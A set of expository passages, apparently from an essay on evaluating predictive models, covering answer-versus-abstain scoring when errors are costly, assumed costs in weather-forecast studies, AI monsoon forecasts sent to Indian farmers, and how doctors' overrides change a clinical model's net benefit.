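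Whether 83% accuracy is good enough depends on how much harm mistakes do. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a model that answers every question averages 0.66 points. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the model averages −0.70, and never answering is better. The model breaks even when a mistake does about five times as much harm as a right answer does good. When mistakes are more harmful than that, the model is useful only if its uncertainty estimates show which answers are likely to be wrong.

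The newest of the five models was GPT-5, from 2025, and two were small open-weight models from earlier years. The leading models of late 2026 may abstain more or less readily, so these results are evidence that the problem existed, but they don't measure how common it is now.

### Assumed costs and actual behaviour

Almost all these studies calculate what would happen if someone followed a fixed rule based on costs. Raeth and Ludwig looked for weather-related decisions whose costs someone had already written down as a formula, and found none. Companies may keep such figures secret for commercial reasons. Raeth and Ludwig therefore invented plausible costs and varied them. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect the real harms and benefits of a particular treatment.

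The consequences of an error can also differ among people who receive the same forecast. In 2025 the Indian government sent monsoon forecasts based on two AI models to about 38 million farmers. Farmers who plant too early may lose the crop if the rain does not last. As Masiwal and colleagues point out, a farmer with no savings might plant only when the forecast probability is very high. The researchers chose the models partly by their rates of misses and false alarms, which are closer to the farmers' concerns than a global weather score. But these rates do not measure how the farmers used the messages or how much they harvested.

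Doctors may also ignore the model's advice. Suppose that doctors at the clinic treat only 60% of the patients Model B selects and also treat 20% of the others, and that their choices are unrelated to who is ill. The net benefit falls from 0.028 to 0.007. A better model could raise the net benefit expected when doctors follow its advice, but leave the actual net benefit almost unchanged if doctors trusted it less. Overriding the model could also raise the net benefit, because a doctor who has examined the patient may have information the model lacks and override it in the right cases.

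Decision curves cannot show which of these would happen. A hospital could find out by giving the model's estimates to some randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' health with that of patients whose doctors follow the best simple policy.
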